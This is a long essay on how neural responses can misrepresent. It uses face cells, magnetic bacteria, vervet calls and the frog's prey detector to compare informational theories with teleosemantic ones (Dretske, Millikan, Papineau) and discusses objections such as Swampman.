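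1. It is a law that faces cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because faces do, and faces do not cause R because the other things do.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question and is not just a fact about how the link arose.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because they used to salivate at food. Without this condition, their salivation might count as meaning "food".

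This seems to give the right answer for the outlet, since it is natural to say that outlets set off the response only because faces do. But a face also has to reach the brain through a pattern of light on the retina, and Fodor himself discussed the difficulty this raises. If faces came to look completely different, they would no longer produce the old pattern and so would no longer set off the response, but the old pattern still would. The link between faces and the response therefore depends on the link between the pattern and the response, and not the other way round. By Fodor's conditions, the response then means the pattern, and since the outlet does produce that pattern, the response to it is not an error. In reality many different patterns can set off the response, so there may be no single link on which all the others depend. In that case the theory assigns the response no content.

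The recordings support this worry. Sharma and colleagues' model predicted the cells' preference for face-like objects from their responses to ordinary objects, which suggests that outlets and faces both seem to drive the cells because they share certain visual features. If so, an outlet's effect on the cells depends on those features rather than on the effect of faces, and there is no particular reason to treat faces as the more basic cause.

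Electrodes pose a different problem, because a well-placed one could make almost any group of neurons fire, whether or not they respond to faces. Its effect therefore does not depend on the effect of faces. If this is true of nearly every brain state, hardly any state meets the second condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also ask what could make one cause depend on another in this way. One answer is that the state means "dog" and we associate foxes with dogs, but this assumes the meaning that the theory needs to explain by the dependence.

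### Usher's statistical theory

The psychologist Marius Usher returned to information, but with a different comparison. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), he argues that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, and not whatever did cause it on a given occasion. As Artiga and Sebastián formulate his theory, a response R represents a thing S if it meets two conditions:

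1. S sets off R more reliably than anything else does: P(R|S) is greater than P(R|any other thing).
2. R is a better sign of S than any other response is: P(S|R) is greater than P(S|any other response).

Suppose that one group of neurons responds mainly to dogs and another to mammals in general. Even if dogs activate the "mammal" group more strongly than any other animal does, that group does not represent dogs under the second condition, because activity in the "dog" group is a better sign that a dog is present.

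Usher's first condition concerns how reliably something causes the response, not how often. An easily frightened animal might become alarmed every time it sees a predator and 9% of the times it sees a shadow. If it sees 10 predators and 1,000 shadows, 90 of its 100 alarms are false. But predators set off the alarm far more reliably, so by this condition they are the better candidate for what it represents. *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) uses this to answer the objection that statistical theories cannot cope with animals that raise many false alarms. Usher thinks errors can occur without any malfunction, as a normal result of sorting things into categories with a noisy brain.

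Usher's theory gives a different result from the table because his conditions compare a particular response with a particular thing, while the table's mutual information is an average over all 1,000 looks. In the original example, faces and face-like objects both set off the response every time, so his theory gives a tie rather than "face". Weissglass (2020) proposes that a signal's content is the event whose surprisal it most reduces (surprisal is high when an event is improbable). This also gives a tie, because the response makes "face" and "face or face-like object" each about 8.3 times as likely as before.

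But suppose that the response occurs to only 10 of the 20 face-like objects. Faces now trigger it 100% of the time, face-like objects 50% of the time, and the combined category, "face or face-like object", 92% of the time. "Face" has the highest percentage, so it counts as the content, and the ten responses to face-like objects are errors. The averaged measure is still higher for the broader content, at 0.45 bits compared with 0.42. This version is closer to the recordings, in which the average response to face-like objects is weaker than the response to faces.

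So statistical theories can allow error, but only by limiting which contents a response could have. "Face, or one of the ten objects that set off the response" also has a success rate of 100%, so there must be a reason to exclude it. Robert Rupert, who proposed a similar theory in 1999, considers only natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances. This excludes an odd list of faces and outlets, but it isn't obvious that faces are a natural kind either. The restriction also doesn't come from the amount of information the response carries.

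The most reliable cause of a state may not be what the state represents. Artiga and Sebastián consider a predator that avoids bees because they sting. Droneflies are harmless but look like bees. Suppose bees and droneflies each have a 60% chance of setting off the predator's warning state, and 40% of the insects it meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. The warning is then false 60% of the time. Because bees do not set it off more reliably than droneflies, the state fails Usher's first condition and cannot mean "bee". If bees then evolved to look a little less like typical bees, droneflies would become the more reliable cause, and the theory would favour "dronefly". But that would not explain why the predator refuses to eat the insects its state represents, since droneflies are good food.

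Face cells provide a similar case. Bardon and colleagues' synthetic images sometimes made a face cell fire more than photographs of faces did. If only very high firing rates count as the response, such images would probably be the most reliable cause of that response. But it would be strange to conclude that the cell represents images that did not exist until the experimenters made them.

Statistical theories also tend to imply contents that are too close to the neural response in the chain of causes. Artiga and Sebastián apply this objection to the FFA. When someone sees a face, the signal passes through the thalamus, a relay station between the eyes and the cortex, and activity there will normally predict the FFA's response better than the presence of a face does. By the statistical test, the FFA represents activity in the thalamus. Even if a rule excluded other brain states, it would be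 hard to find a content that predicts the response better than "face-looking thing", because people recognise faces by how they look. An outlet that looks like a face would then fit the content.

Each step in a causal chain can preserve or lose information about the start of the chain, but cannot add to it. Pohl and colleagues use this theorem, the data processing inequality, to explain why sensitivity to a feature cannot rise from one stage of visual processing to the next. The theorem also implies that if a face affects the FFA only through the light that reaches the eye, the FFA's response must carry at least as much information about the pattern of light as about the face.

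Eliasmith (2005) combines statistical dependence with an account of how later stages decode a response. As Artiga and Sebastián describe his approach, a response cannot represent anything linked to it by a computation inside the brain. They object that this does not rule out things that look like faces, which are outside the brain, and that it wrongly rules out states that represent other states of the brain or body.

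A good theory should not rule out all disjunctive contents, since some neural responses may represent one thing or another. Different mixtures of wavelengths can have the same effect on the three types of colour-sensitive cell in the human eye. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a response to two such colours represents either one, not just the one that triggers it slightly more often. Rupert allowed for such cases by letting a state represent several kinds if their success rates are roughly equal. But the rates for bees and droneflies might also be roughly equal, and in that case the predator is making mistakes. The probabilities can be identical in a case of error and a case of disjunctive content, so something else must distinguish them.

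### Do retinal neurons represent touch?

If you press gently on the side of a closed eye, you may see a patch of light. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, use this effect to argue against judging what neurons represent by their responses alone. They take it as evidence that pressure can activate retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Neuroscientists would consider it absurd to conclude that these cells represent touch as well as light. Yet an experiment would seem to confirm this, since the cells would respond to both, and a hypothesis that mentions both would predict their activity better than one that mentions only light. Neuroscientists also don't think that the vestibular system, which gives us our sense of balance, represents how much someone has drunk, though alcohol affects its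 activity.

This is the disjunction problem again, with "light or touch" in place of "face or face-like object". Because pressure on the eye is so much rarer than light, the broader content might add very little information. But it would still add some, and recording more cells under more kinds of pressure would only confirm that. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neural data can decide conclusively between two hypotheses about what a neuron represents. Their claim is about how scientists can identify representations, not about what representations are.

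The argument depends on everyone agreeing that the retina does not represent touch. Someone committed to the simple theory could accept that it does, just as they could accept that the FFA represents outlets. But this is much harder to accept for the retina, because neuroscientists would have to give up a distinction they already make between what a cell responds to and what its responses are about. They don't base that distinction on the responses, so they must base it on something else, which Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein think is the belief that the eye evolved for seeing.

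Observing behaviour would not remove the need for such a belief. They imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which moves towards whichever receptors are active. Both stimuli produce the same movement, so its behaviour fits "light" and "light or touch" equally well. If its ancestors usually found food in well-lit water and gained no similar benefit from moving towards a touch, there would be a reason to call the receptors light receptors and the response to touch a side effect.

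The eye is an easy case because hardly anyone disputes what it is for. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein describe a harder case, in which a neuron in the visual cortex responds only to long, rope-like shapes. A scientist who thinks that such neurons help animals avoid danger may say that it represents snakes, and that its response to a garden hose is a misrepresentation. Another, who thinks that the visual cortex's function is to describe the scene accurately, may say that the neuron represents elongated objects and that its response to the hose is correct. The two scientists can agree on every recording and still disagree about what the neuron represents, because each can classify responses as correct or mistaken to suit their own view. According to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, only agreement about the neuron's function would settle the question, and they admit that there is no clear-cut way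 to determine that function.

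## How can a biological function make a neural response false?

The two scientists in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's example disagree about what a neuron is for. If there is a fact about what it is for, that fact might also make some of its responses mistaken. A smoke alarm is for detecting fires, so it gives a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off.

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which the content of a representation depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A smoke alarm gets its function from its designers' intentions, but nobody designed the visual cortex, and a theory of content cannot rely on intentions because they have content themselves. Most supporters of teleosemantics therefore look for the source of functions in natural selection and similar processes.

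### What a trait is for

A trait's selected function is the past effect that explains why selection favoured or kept it. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga says the function of kidneys is to filter waste from the blood, because this explains why natural selection favoured them. Other effects are not functions, even if they occur regularly. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so thumping is not a function of the heart.

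The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a looser definition in the 1970s, on which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that Wright came to accept, in which a man grips a pole and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does, but letting current through is not the grip's function. Wright responded by requiring the effect to be a benefit, while others require a process of selection.

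A trait can have a function it can't perform. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, explain that this is possible because a trait's function depends on its history, whereas its abilities depend on its present structure. In tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements, the muscular system still has the function it evolved to perform, even though it can't perform it.

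A trait can also fail to perform its function when nothing is wrong with it. A healthy heart can't circulate blood if the vessels around it are blocked. This kind of failure matters more for the electrical outlet, because healthy brains respond to the outlet. If a neural response has the function of occurring when a face is present, it fails to perform that function whenever an outlet triggers it, even if every neuron is working normally.

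We might naturally say that the response is "supposed to" occur only to faces. Supporters of teleosemantics use this phrase to describe the response's history, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. The relevant history may be fairly recent. For example, natural selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but flight is no longer the function of a penguin's flippers.

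### Function as a present contribution

Robert Cummins proposed a notion of function in 1975 that does not depend on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. A physiologist can explain circulation by describing what the heart, valves and vessels each contribute, without knowing how any of them evolved.

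On Cummins's notion of function alone, a part cannot fail to perform its function. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin does not have the function of secreting it, because it contributes no melatonin to anything. A part's function also depends on which activity the researcher wants to explain. Someone who studies how people recognise their friends might describe the FFA as contributing a response to faces, and someone who studies pareidolia might describe it as contributing a response to outlets. Both descriptions could be accurate, and neither would make the response to an outlet an error.

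Some supporters of this approach reply that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction. Others count a part as abnormal if it behaves in a statistically unusual way. But that standard doesn't obviously make the response to the outlet an error, since healthy people regularly respond to face-like objects. Supporters of selected functions also use Cummins's kind of analysis, and deny only that it explains how something can go wrong.

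### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

In 1986 and 1988, Dretske combined his earlier theory of information with the idea of function. He used "indicate" for carrying information in his strict sense, so nothing can indicate a condition that does not hold. But a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

Roughly, R represents C on this theory if learning or natural selection recruited R to cause some movement because R indicated C. Dretske illustrates indication with a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, so a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels will ring them too, and a ring will no longer indicate a visitor. We can extend the example to include error by adding that the residents had already formed the habit of going to the door because rings used to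 indicate visitors. If that history gave the ring its function, the ring keeps that function, and is false when a squirrel causes it.

The later theory also answers Fodor's objection to Dretske's original theory, that a fox could have set off a child's "dog" state during training. On the later theory, the state's content depends on what actually made it useful, not on everything that could have set it off. A fox that the child never saw cannot have helped to recruit the state.

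Even so, the same history can support more than one content. Some ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. These pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, and so down to sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This looks like a mistake that does not depend on anyone's interpretation, which is what Dretske was looking for.

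He saw, however, that one can describe the magnetosomes' function in two ways. If their function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, the bar magnet makes them misrepresent. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are correct, because the bar magnet has changed that field. Their history fits both descriptions, since the bacteria's ancestors found the sediment by following the field. The same difficulty arises for face cells, because a brain that detects faces by detecting certain visual features has a history of detecting both.

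The difficulty would remain even if the bacteria had another way to find the sediment. If they could also detect reduced light, their internal state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". In 1986, Dretske therefore restricted definite content to creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. The list of possible cues is then never complete, so there is no fixed set of alternatives for the state to represent.

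Face cells may be an example of such learning. Arcaro and colleagues found that these cells respond to a face hidden by a paper bag, apparently because of the body below it. If the cells learned to do this, they acquired a way to detect faces without relying on facial features. That would count against the content "face-like pattern". It would count against "face-like pattern or thing on top of a body" only if the cells could go on to learn further cues.

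The philosopher Barry Loewer objected to the learning requirement by pointing out that learning ends at death, when the list of cues is complete after all. The requirement also implies that a creature with only innate senses could not misrepresent anything. In 1988, Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content but kept it for content that explains behaviour. This brought back the question of why an innate sensory state should represent the sediment rather than the magnetic field.

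Dretske's definition of indication also makes recruitment hard to explain. Selection can't favour a state R for indicating C unless R does indicate C. By his strict standard, this means R must never occur without C during recruitment. That condition would fail if a monkey's face cells responded to a face-like object while they were still acquiring their function.

### Millikan and the needs of the consumer

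Ruth Millikan's theory, which she published in 1984 and condensed in 1989, starts from what happens to a representation after it is produced, and does not require R ever to have guaranteed C. For example, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer of the signal, and the beavers that dive are its consumers. Within one animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a system that controls movement.

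Artiga sets out a version of the theory that allows one to find the content of a signal in four steps:

1. Identify a producer and a consumer that selection has shaped to work together.
2. Find the consumer's function. For the beavers' response to the splash, it is escaping from danger.
3. Explain how consumers of this kind performed that function on the past occasions when they did perform it. Millikan calls this the Normal explanation, with a capital N.
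4. Find the condition that even the least detailed explanation of this kind has to mention. That condition is the content.

Diving at the splash of another beaver's tail helped a beaver's ancestors when danger was nearby, but otherwise wasted time and energy. An explanation of how diving helped them therefore has to mention danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. If a beaver slaps the water because of a floating log, the splash is false.

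The restriction to the least detailed explanation keeps most other conditions out of the content. A short explanation of how hearts circulate blood includes a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A longer one would add the source of the impulses, and a complete one would include gravity. Beavers also need gravity to dive, but it would be odd if the splash meant "there is danger and gravity is normal". Gravity can also be excluded by counting only conditions that are specific to the signal, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to several interpreters of Millikan. Gravity isn't specific to the splash, because it is present whether or not a beaver slaps the water.

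Artiga also applies the theory to a state inside an animal. Red-backed salamanders forage less when they detect the odour of garter snakes, which eat them. An internal state connects the odour to the change in behaviour. Foraging less is useful only when a predator is nearby; otherwise the salamander loses a chance to feed or mate. The state therefore represents a predator, not an odour. If a researcher adds the odour to a tank with no snake, the state is false, even though the salamander's senses are working properly.

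The same reasoning favours "oxygen-free sediment" as the content of the bacteria's magnetosomes, because following the magnetic field helped the bacteria only when it led them to the sediment. Dretske found that two things the magnetosomes indicated were equally good candidates for their content. On Millikan's theory, the content is the one that explains the benefit.

"Normal" conditions can be rare. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, and the Normal explanation of how sperm do this has to mention an egg, but nearly all sperm die without meeting one. Similarly, the condition that a signal represents has to be present when the consumer succeeds, but the consumer may succeed on only a small minority of occasions. These successes need only be frequent or valuable enough for selection to favour the system.

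Usher's theory couldn't give the content "bee" to the warning state of Artiga and Sebastián's imaginary predator, because harmless droneflies set it off as reliably as bees do. Millikan's theory can, because unlike the statistical theories, it doesn't base content on which insect sets off the state more reliably. The predator loses a meal when it avoids a dronefly and escapes a sting when it avoids a bee, so natural selection favoured the avoidance because of bees.

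Millikan also holds that signals belong to sets, and that a rule connects each set to the world. When a honeybee returns from nectar, it performs a "waggle dance", whose length and direction correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. The rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before. It also allows errors of degree. If a dance sends bees 300 metres north and the nectar is 500 metres north, the dance is false, even though the direction is correct. A population of neurons might work similarly, with different patterns of activity for different faces. A pattern could then misrepresent one person's face as another's while correctly representing that there was a face.

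In later work on neuroscience, Millikan argues that "representation", like "signal" or "map", is a word for things with a certain kind of function. She concludes that neuroscientists need no special technical sense of the word. In her view, firing patterns count as representations, as road maps and animal calls do, because something uses their correspondence with the world to do its job. She accepts that this includes some very simple devices, such as the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. Its metal arms rise and fall and adjust the supply of steam, and Millikan thinks their height represents the pressure in the engine. She also denies that a thing has to cause its representation, since people can represent future events.

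Applying this to face cells requires knowing which systems use their activity, and for what. If later stages use it to work out who someone is or where they are looking, those stages can normally succeed only when there is a face. The content would then be "face", or something close to it, and the response to the outlet would be false. But if later stages use the activity to describe shapes, they could succeed with the outlet as well. Recording from the face cells alone won't show how later stages use their activity.

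### Papineau and the vervet monkeys

David Papineau developed a related theory at about the same time. In *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016), he illustrates it with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes them run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each call represents the threat for which the monkeys' response is appropriate. The eagle call still means "eagle" even if passing clouds and low aeroplanes also regularly cause monkeys to give it.

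He generalises this as follows. Suppose a consumer responds to R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. R represents C if C is the condition that ensures B will lead to E. In the vervets' case, B is looking up, E is surviving, and C is the presence of an eagle.

The end that a biological function serves is often more specific than survival. The heart's function is to pump blood, because this is its most immediate contribution to the circulatory system. The heart still performs this function if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Likewise, the function of thirst is to get water into the body. A state that guides a thirsty monkey to water represents water even if the monkey has a stomach disease that stops it from benefiting from the drink.

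Papineau also allows that a consumer's purpose may be to produce further representations. A part of the visual system that detects edges might pass its results to a later part, which uses them to represent whole objects. The first part's activity represents edges because the later part uses it in a way appropriate to edges. This makes the theory easier to apply to the FFA, which is many processing steps away from any muscle.

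Critics object that truth and biological success do not always coincide, and Papineau considers a hypothetical case in which the vervets are so cautious that most of their eagle calls are false. He points out that a monkey that looks up at a cloud has wasted its effort. Only the true calls bring any benefit, so only they explain what the call is for.

In another of Papineau's cases, a false belief leads to success by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey's desire for water is satisfied, but the belief has not performed its specific function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Papineau compares the belief to camouflage that saves an insect without hiding it, because the camouflage delights a child whose laughter scares away a bird.

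These replies allow a neural response to be false even when it is harmless or helpful. If seeing a face in an outlet made someone smile, that would not make the response to the outlet correct, unless effects like that explain why the response exists.

### Functions that arise within a lifetime

People can represent microwave ovens and television celebrities, which did not exist when our brains evolved. Teleosemantics could not easily explain this if all functions came from evolution. Many of its supporters therefore allow functions to arise during an individual's life. Dretske relied on conditioning, and Papineau on learning more generally. Shea also derives functions from contributions to an individual's own survival.

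Justin Garson has proposed that selection can take place among the structures of a single brain. Garson and Papineau give a deliberately simple example, in which a rat enters a new environment containing red things, which it can eat, and blue things, which it can't:

1. One neuron tends to fire when the rat is near something red, and another when it is near something blue. Both connect to a third neuron, which makes the rat try to eat.
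2. The rat approaches a red thing, the "red" connection becomes active, and the rat gets food.
3. The rat approaches a blue thing, the "blue" connection becomes active, and the rat gets nothing.
4. As a result, the brain keeps the "red" connection and eliminates the "blue" one.

The "red" connection now has the function of causing the rat to feed, because causing feeding led the brain to keep it. Feeding succeeds only if there is something edible, so on the orthodox view the connection's activity represents something edible. If a red plastic bead later activates the connection, that activity is false. On Neander's theory, content depends on what the producer responds to, so the activity would have the content "red" and the bead would not make it false.

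Some philosophers deny that this is selection. In evolution, organisms that do well leave more offspring, which inherit their traits. The brain keeps some connections and discards others, but the connections don't have offspring. Justine Kingsbury compares this with a person who keeps one hypothesis and rejects another, since the hypothesis that is kept lasts longer but doesn't reproduce.

Garson and Papineau accept that the connections don't reproduce. A successful connection may help its neuron to grow others, but they see no reason to think that the new ones would resemble it in particular. They compare this to a woman who has a second child because her first brought her so much joy. The first child is a cause of the second, but not its parent. But they argue that a structure can have a function without reproducing. If it outlasts others in the same population because of some effect it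 has, producing that effect can be its function.

One objection is that this theory assigns functions to too many things. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but being hard isn't their function. The restriction to a population might exclude pebbles if its members have to compete, as connections between neurons do when one survives at the expense of another. Without some such limit, the theory would be open to counterexamples like Wright's man on the pole.

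For face cells, it also matters why the brain keeps a connection. The rat's brain keeps one because of food. Arcaro and colleagues suggest only that face cells learn from seeing faces on top of bodies. If repeated exposure is enough to strengthen a connection, whether or not it helps the monkey, the connection may have no function of this kind. Finding out would require studying how the connections develop and what they do for the animal during that time.

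### Swampman

Donald Davidson introduced the best-known objection to historical theories of content in 1987. In his thought experiment, particles collide by chance and form a perfect physical duplicate of Davidson, called "Swampman", who has no ancestors and no past. Swampman talks to Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But if functions come from a history of selection, none of his parts has a function, and if content comes from functions, he has no beliefs or perceptions. His FFA would respond to an outlet exactly as Davidson's did, but the response would be neither true nor false.

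Many people find this very hard to accept. It is also uncomfortable for neuroscience, because on a historical theory, what a neuron represents depends partly on facts that nobody can observe by studying the neuron as it is now. No recording of Swampman's brain, for example, could reveal what it lacks.

One response is to define functions without appealing to past selection. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction, which makes them much less dependent on the past. These definitions might give Swampman's states content straight away. But Garson and Papineau think that theories without selection have trouble explaining how a trait can malfunction, and the ability to explain this was the main attraction of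 the historical approach.

Others try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. In the real world, anything as intricately organised as an eye results from selection or design, so we assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing. Neander argues that this habit misleads us in such an unrealistic case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consciousness makes the point less convincing for thoughts than for eyes. If Swampman's experience depends only on his present physical state, he can have a sensation of red. It then seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the body's present state, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious being must have states with content.

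Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. People used water long before they knew that it was H₂O, and they might have wrongly thought that it could be made of something else. Similarly, if thoughts are states with a certain kind of history, Swampman has no thoughts, though we may find it easy to imagine that he has them. This reply works only if there are other good reasons to accept the theory.

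Papineau thinks it doesn't matter whether Swampman would have thoughts, because teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world. Some critics reply that there are actual cases like Swampman's. Peter Schulte argues that even the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts is a problem, because the theory was supposed to reduce content to something else.

If Garson and Papineau are right about connections between neurons, Swampman might not lack content for long. As soon as he started to learn, his brain would begin to keep some connections and discard others, and those it kept could acquire functions. He would still lack content in his first moments, but this makes the consequence less extreme than it seems.

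### Does the theory presuppose representation?

Papineau claims that his account explains representation "without presupposing it". He considers the idea that a signal gets its meaning from how someone interprets it. If interpreting means having further thoughts, those thoughts need contents of their own, and the explanation never ends. In his theory, a consumer interprets a signal just by acting in a way that suits some condition.

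*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) argues that teleosemantics nevertheless presupposes representation when it has to explain how representation first arose. The question interests Wu partly because large language models perform very well on many tasks without clearly having acquired such representations. Wu accepts that natural selection and biological functions don't presuppose representation. Wu thinks the problem comes from the consumer, because selection can give a state content only if the state already belongs to an organisation that uses it in the right way, which Wu describes as using it as a guiding representation. The theory would then explain what a state represents in a system that already has representations, but not how such systems arose. Saying that the organisation is innate would only move the question back to the species' ancestors.

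This leaves the explanation of error in existing brains largely intact, and Wu does not dispute that teleosemantics may succeed as an account of what fixes content. The charge may not succeed even for the origin of representation, depending on what "use" means. Before Wu's paper, Artiga had argued that one can define interpretation in purely functional or causal terms. A consumer interprets a representation by taking it as input, and has the selected function of producing some activity, such as behaviour. That wording still mentions a representation, but in Artiga's formal definition the producer makes simply a "state", which counts as a representation because it stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions.

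An imaginary example shows how, on this definition, representation might begin without anything already using the neural activity as a representation. A mutation in a small sea creature connects a light-sensitive cell to a muscle, so that the creature darts away whenever a shadow falls on it. At this stage, the cell's activity has no function, because selection has not yet favored its effect, and it represents nothing. But some shadows come from predators, so creatures with the connection leave more offspring. After enough generations, the cell's activity has the function of making the creature dart away when a predator is near, and it is false when the shadow comes from a cloud.

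In reply to a similar objection, Wu argues that a physical description of how a mechanism works doesn't explain why its states count as representations, and that any explanation of this will describe a system already organised to use them as representations. A supporter of teleosemantics would say that having the right history is all there is to being a representation. On that view, the theory isn't circular, though it may be wrong about what representation is.

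Wu does use a more demanding notion of representation, on which a state misrepresents only if the system's own organisation detects the failure. An outside observer's judgement is not enough. The sea creature can flee from a cloud without anything in it registering the mistake. The human brain may come closer to meeting Wu's standard, if Wardle and colleagues are right that it quickly corrects its first response to a face-like object. But many philosophers who discuss error in frogs and bacteria don't require the system to detect its own errors, and on their view a state can be false even if the animal never finds out.

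## What does the frog's prey detector represent?

Philosophers often test theories of content on the frog, because it hunts in a simple way and physiologists have studied its vision closely. A frog will snap at a small moving pellet much as it would at a fly. Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about whether the neural activity behind that snap misrepresents the pellet, even when they agree about how the frog's visual system works and how it evolved.

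### What the frog's eye responds to

The example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). Frogs seem to ignore food that doesn't move, and will starve to death surrounded by it. But they leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, so a dangled piece of meat or almost any other small moving object will fool them.

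Earlier researchers had studied the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that its cells detect more complicated patterns, so they also used things a frog would eat, things it would flee from and various geometrical shapes. Each frog faced the inside of a grey metal dome 14 inches across. The researchers attached the objects to small magnets on the inner surface and moved them with a larger magnet outside, while recording from single fibres in the optic nerve or from the ends of those fibres in the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain.

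The researchers found four main groups of fibres. One responded to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth, which they called "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects with a curved outline. These fibres responded to objects up to 3 degrees wide (a degree was about 3 millimetres on the dome), and most strongly to an object about half as wide as the fibre's receptive field. A straight edge had no effect. When the researchers moved an 8-degree square into a receptive field about 7 degrees wide, the fibre responded well if a corner entered first and not at all if a side did. If a small object stopped inside the field, the fibre kept firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response for good.

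The object also had to move relative to its background. The researchers waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye and got no response. Moving a fly-sized object across the picture produced a strong response, but fixing the object to the picture and moving both together produced none.

Convexity detectors respond to roughly the things that frogs try to eat, which is why people came to think of them as "bug detectors". But the frogs in these experiments lay motionless, so the researchers could not check whether a fibre's activity led the frog to snap. Later work also found no retinal cell type in frogs or toads that responds only to prey.

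### Cardboard worms

From the 1960s, the neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied the behaviour and neurons of the common toad. According to doc.surf's *vision in toads*, he put a toad in a small glass cylinder, moved a strip of cardboard around it, and recorded how often the toad turned towards the strip. Turning towards prey is the first step in catching it.

Ewert varied the cardboard's size along and across its direction of movement. A strip that moved lengthways, like a worm, made toads turn, and a longer strip worked better, up to a point. The same strip was less effective when it moved sideways, and lengthening it made toads treat it even less like prey. This was true whichever way the strip crossed the toad's visual field. So "small, dark and moving" only roughly describes what makes a toad hunt, because the same piece of cardboard can look like prey or not depending on whether it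 moves lengthways or sideways.

The cells in the toad's retina did not make this distinction. They responded to an object's size, especially across its direction of movement. The cells whose responses tracked the toad's behaviour were in the tectum, in a class Ewert labelled T5.2. They responded more to strips that were longer in the direction of movement and less to strips that were longer across it, but none responded to only one shape.

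The selectivity of T5.2 cells seems to come partly from inhibition by the pretectal thalamus, an area in front of the tectum. Some neurons there respond best to objects that extend across the direction in which the objects move. After damage to this area, T5.2 cells responded to large moving objects that had not affected them before. The toads also hunted less selectively, and even tried to catch things that appeared to move only because the toads themselves were moving.

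### Three contents and a pellet

Philosophers usually simplify the physiology to a single state that occurs when something small, dark and moving passes a frog, and that makes the frog snap. In toads, activity in the T5.2 cells fits this description better than activity in the retina does.

Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, lists three contents that theorists have proposed for the frog's state: "fly", "food" and "something small, dark and moving". In each case, the state also represents the thing as being there now. The table shows whether the state would be correct if various moving things set it off.

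| Content | Fly | Small, dark piece of meat | Small, dark, inedible pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly" | Correct | Error | Error | Error |
| "Frog food" | Correct | Correct | Error | Error |
| "Something small, dark and moving" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Error |

The example of the hand is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs. The detector's response is an error in these cases, whichever of the three contents it has.

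"Fly" is the least plausible of the three because it would make the state false whenever a frog caught a worm. The more serious dispute is between "food" and "something small, dark and moving", which differ in the table only in the case of the pellet.

### The case for "food"

On Millikan's theory, a representation's content is the condition that explains how its consumers succeeded in the past. One consumer of the frog's visual state is the digestive system, which depends on the frog's snaps for something to digest. Past snaps helped the digestive system do its job only if there was food where the frog snapped. Whether the food was dark made no difference to digestion. Snaps at inedible things don't help explain why frogs have the digestive systems they have. The state therefore represents food, and it is false when a pellet sets it off.

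Besides the digestive system, another consumer is the system that controls how the frog turns towards its target. One could describe its function as turning the frog either towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that looking at consumers does not by itself settle which of these the detector represents. Millikan's further requirement that the content explain past success settles it in favour of food, because turning towards inedible things, however accurately, never fed the frog's ancestors.

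Critics have objected that this requirement makes the content too specific. A snap might not benefit a frog if the fly carried a disease or if a crow was standing nearby, so the content seems to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby", which is absurd. We can partly answer this objection with Papineau's point that functions are often more specific than survival. If the frog digests the fly, its digestive system has performed its function, even if a crow then eats the frog. But a disease that interfered with digestion would be harder to keep out of the content.

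Another problem is that a frog can catch only what it can see, so if an explanation of how frogs fed themselves has to mention food, perhaps it also has to mention the light the food reflected and the image on the frog's retina. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether Millikan's theory can exclude these nearer links in the causal chain from what the detector represents.

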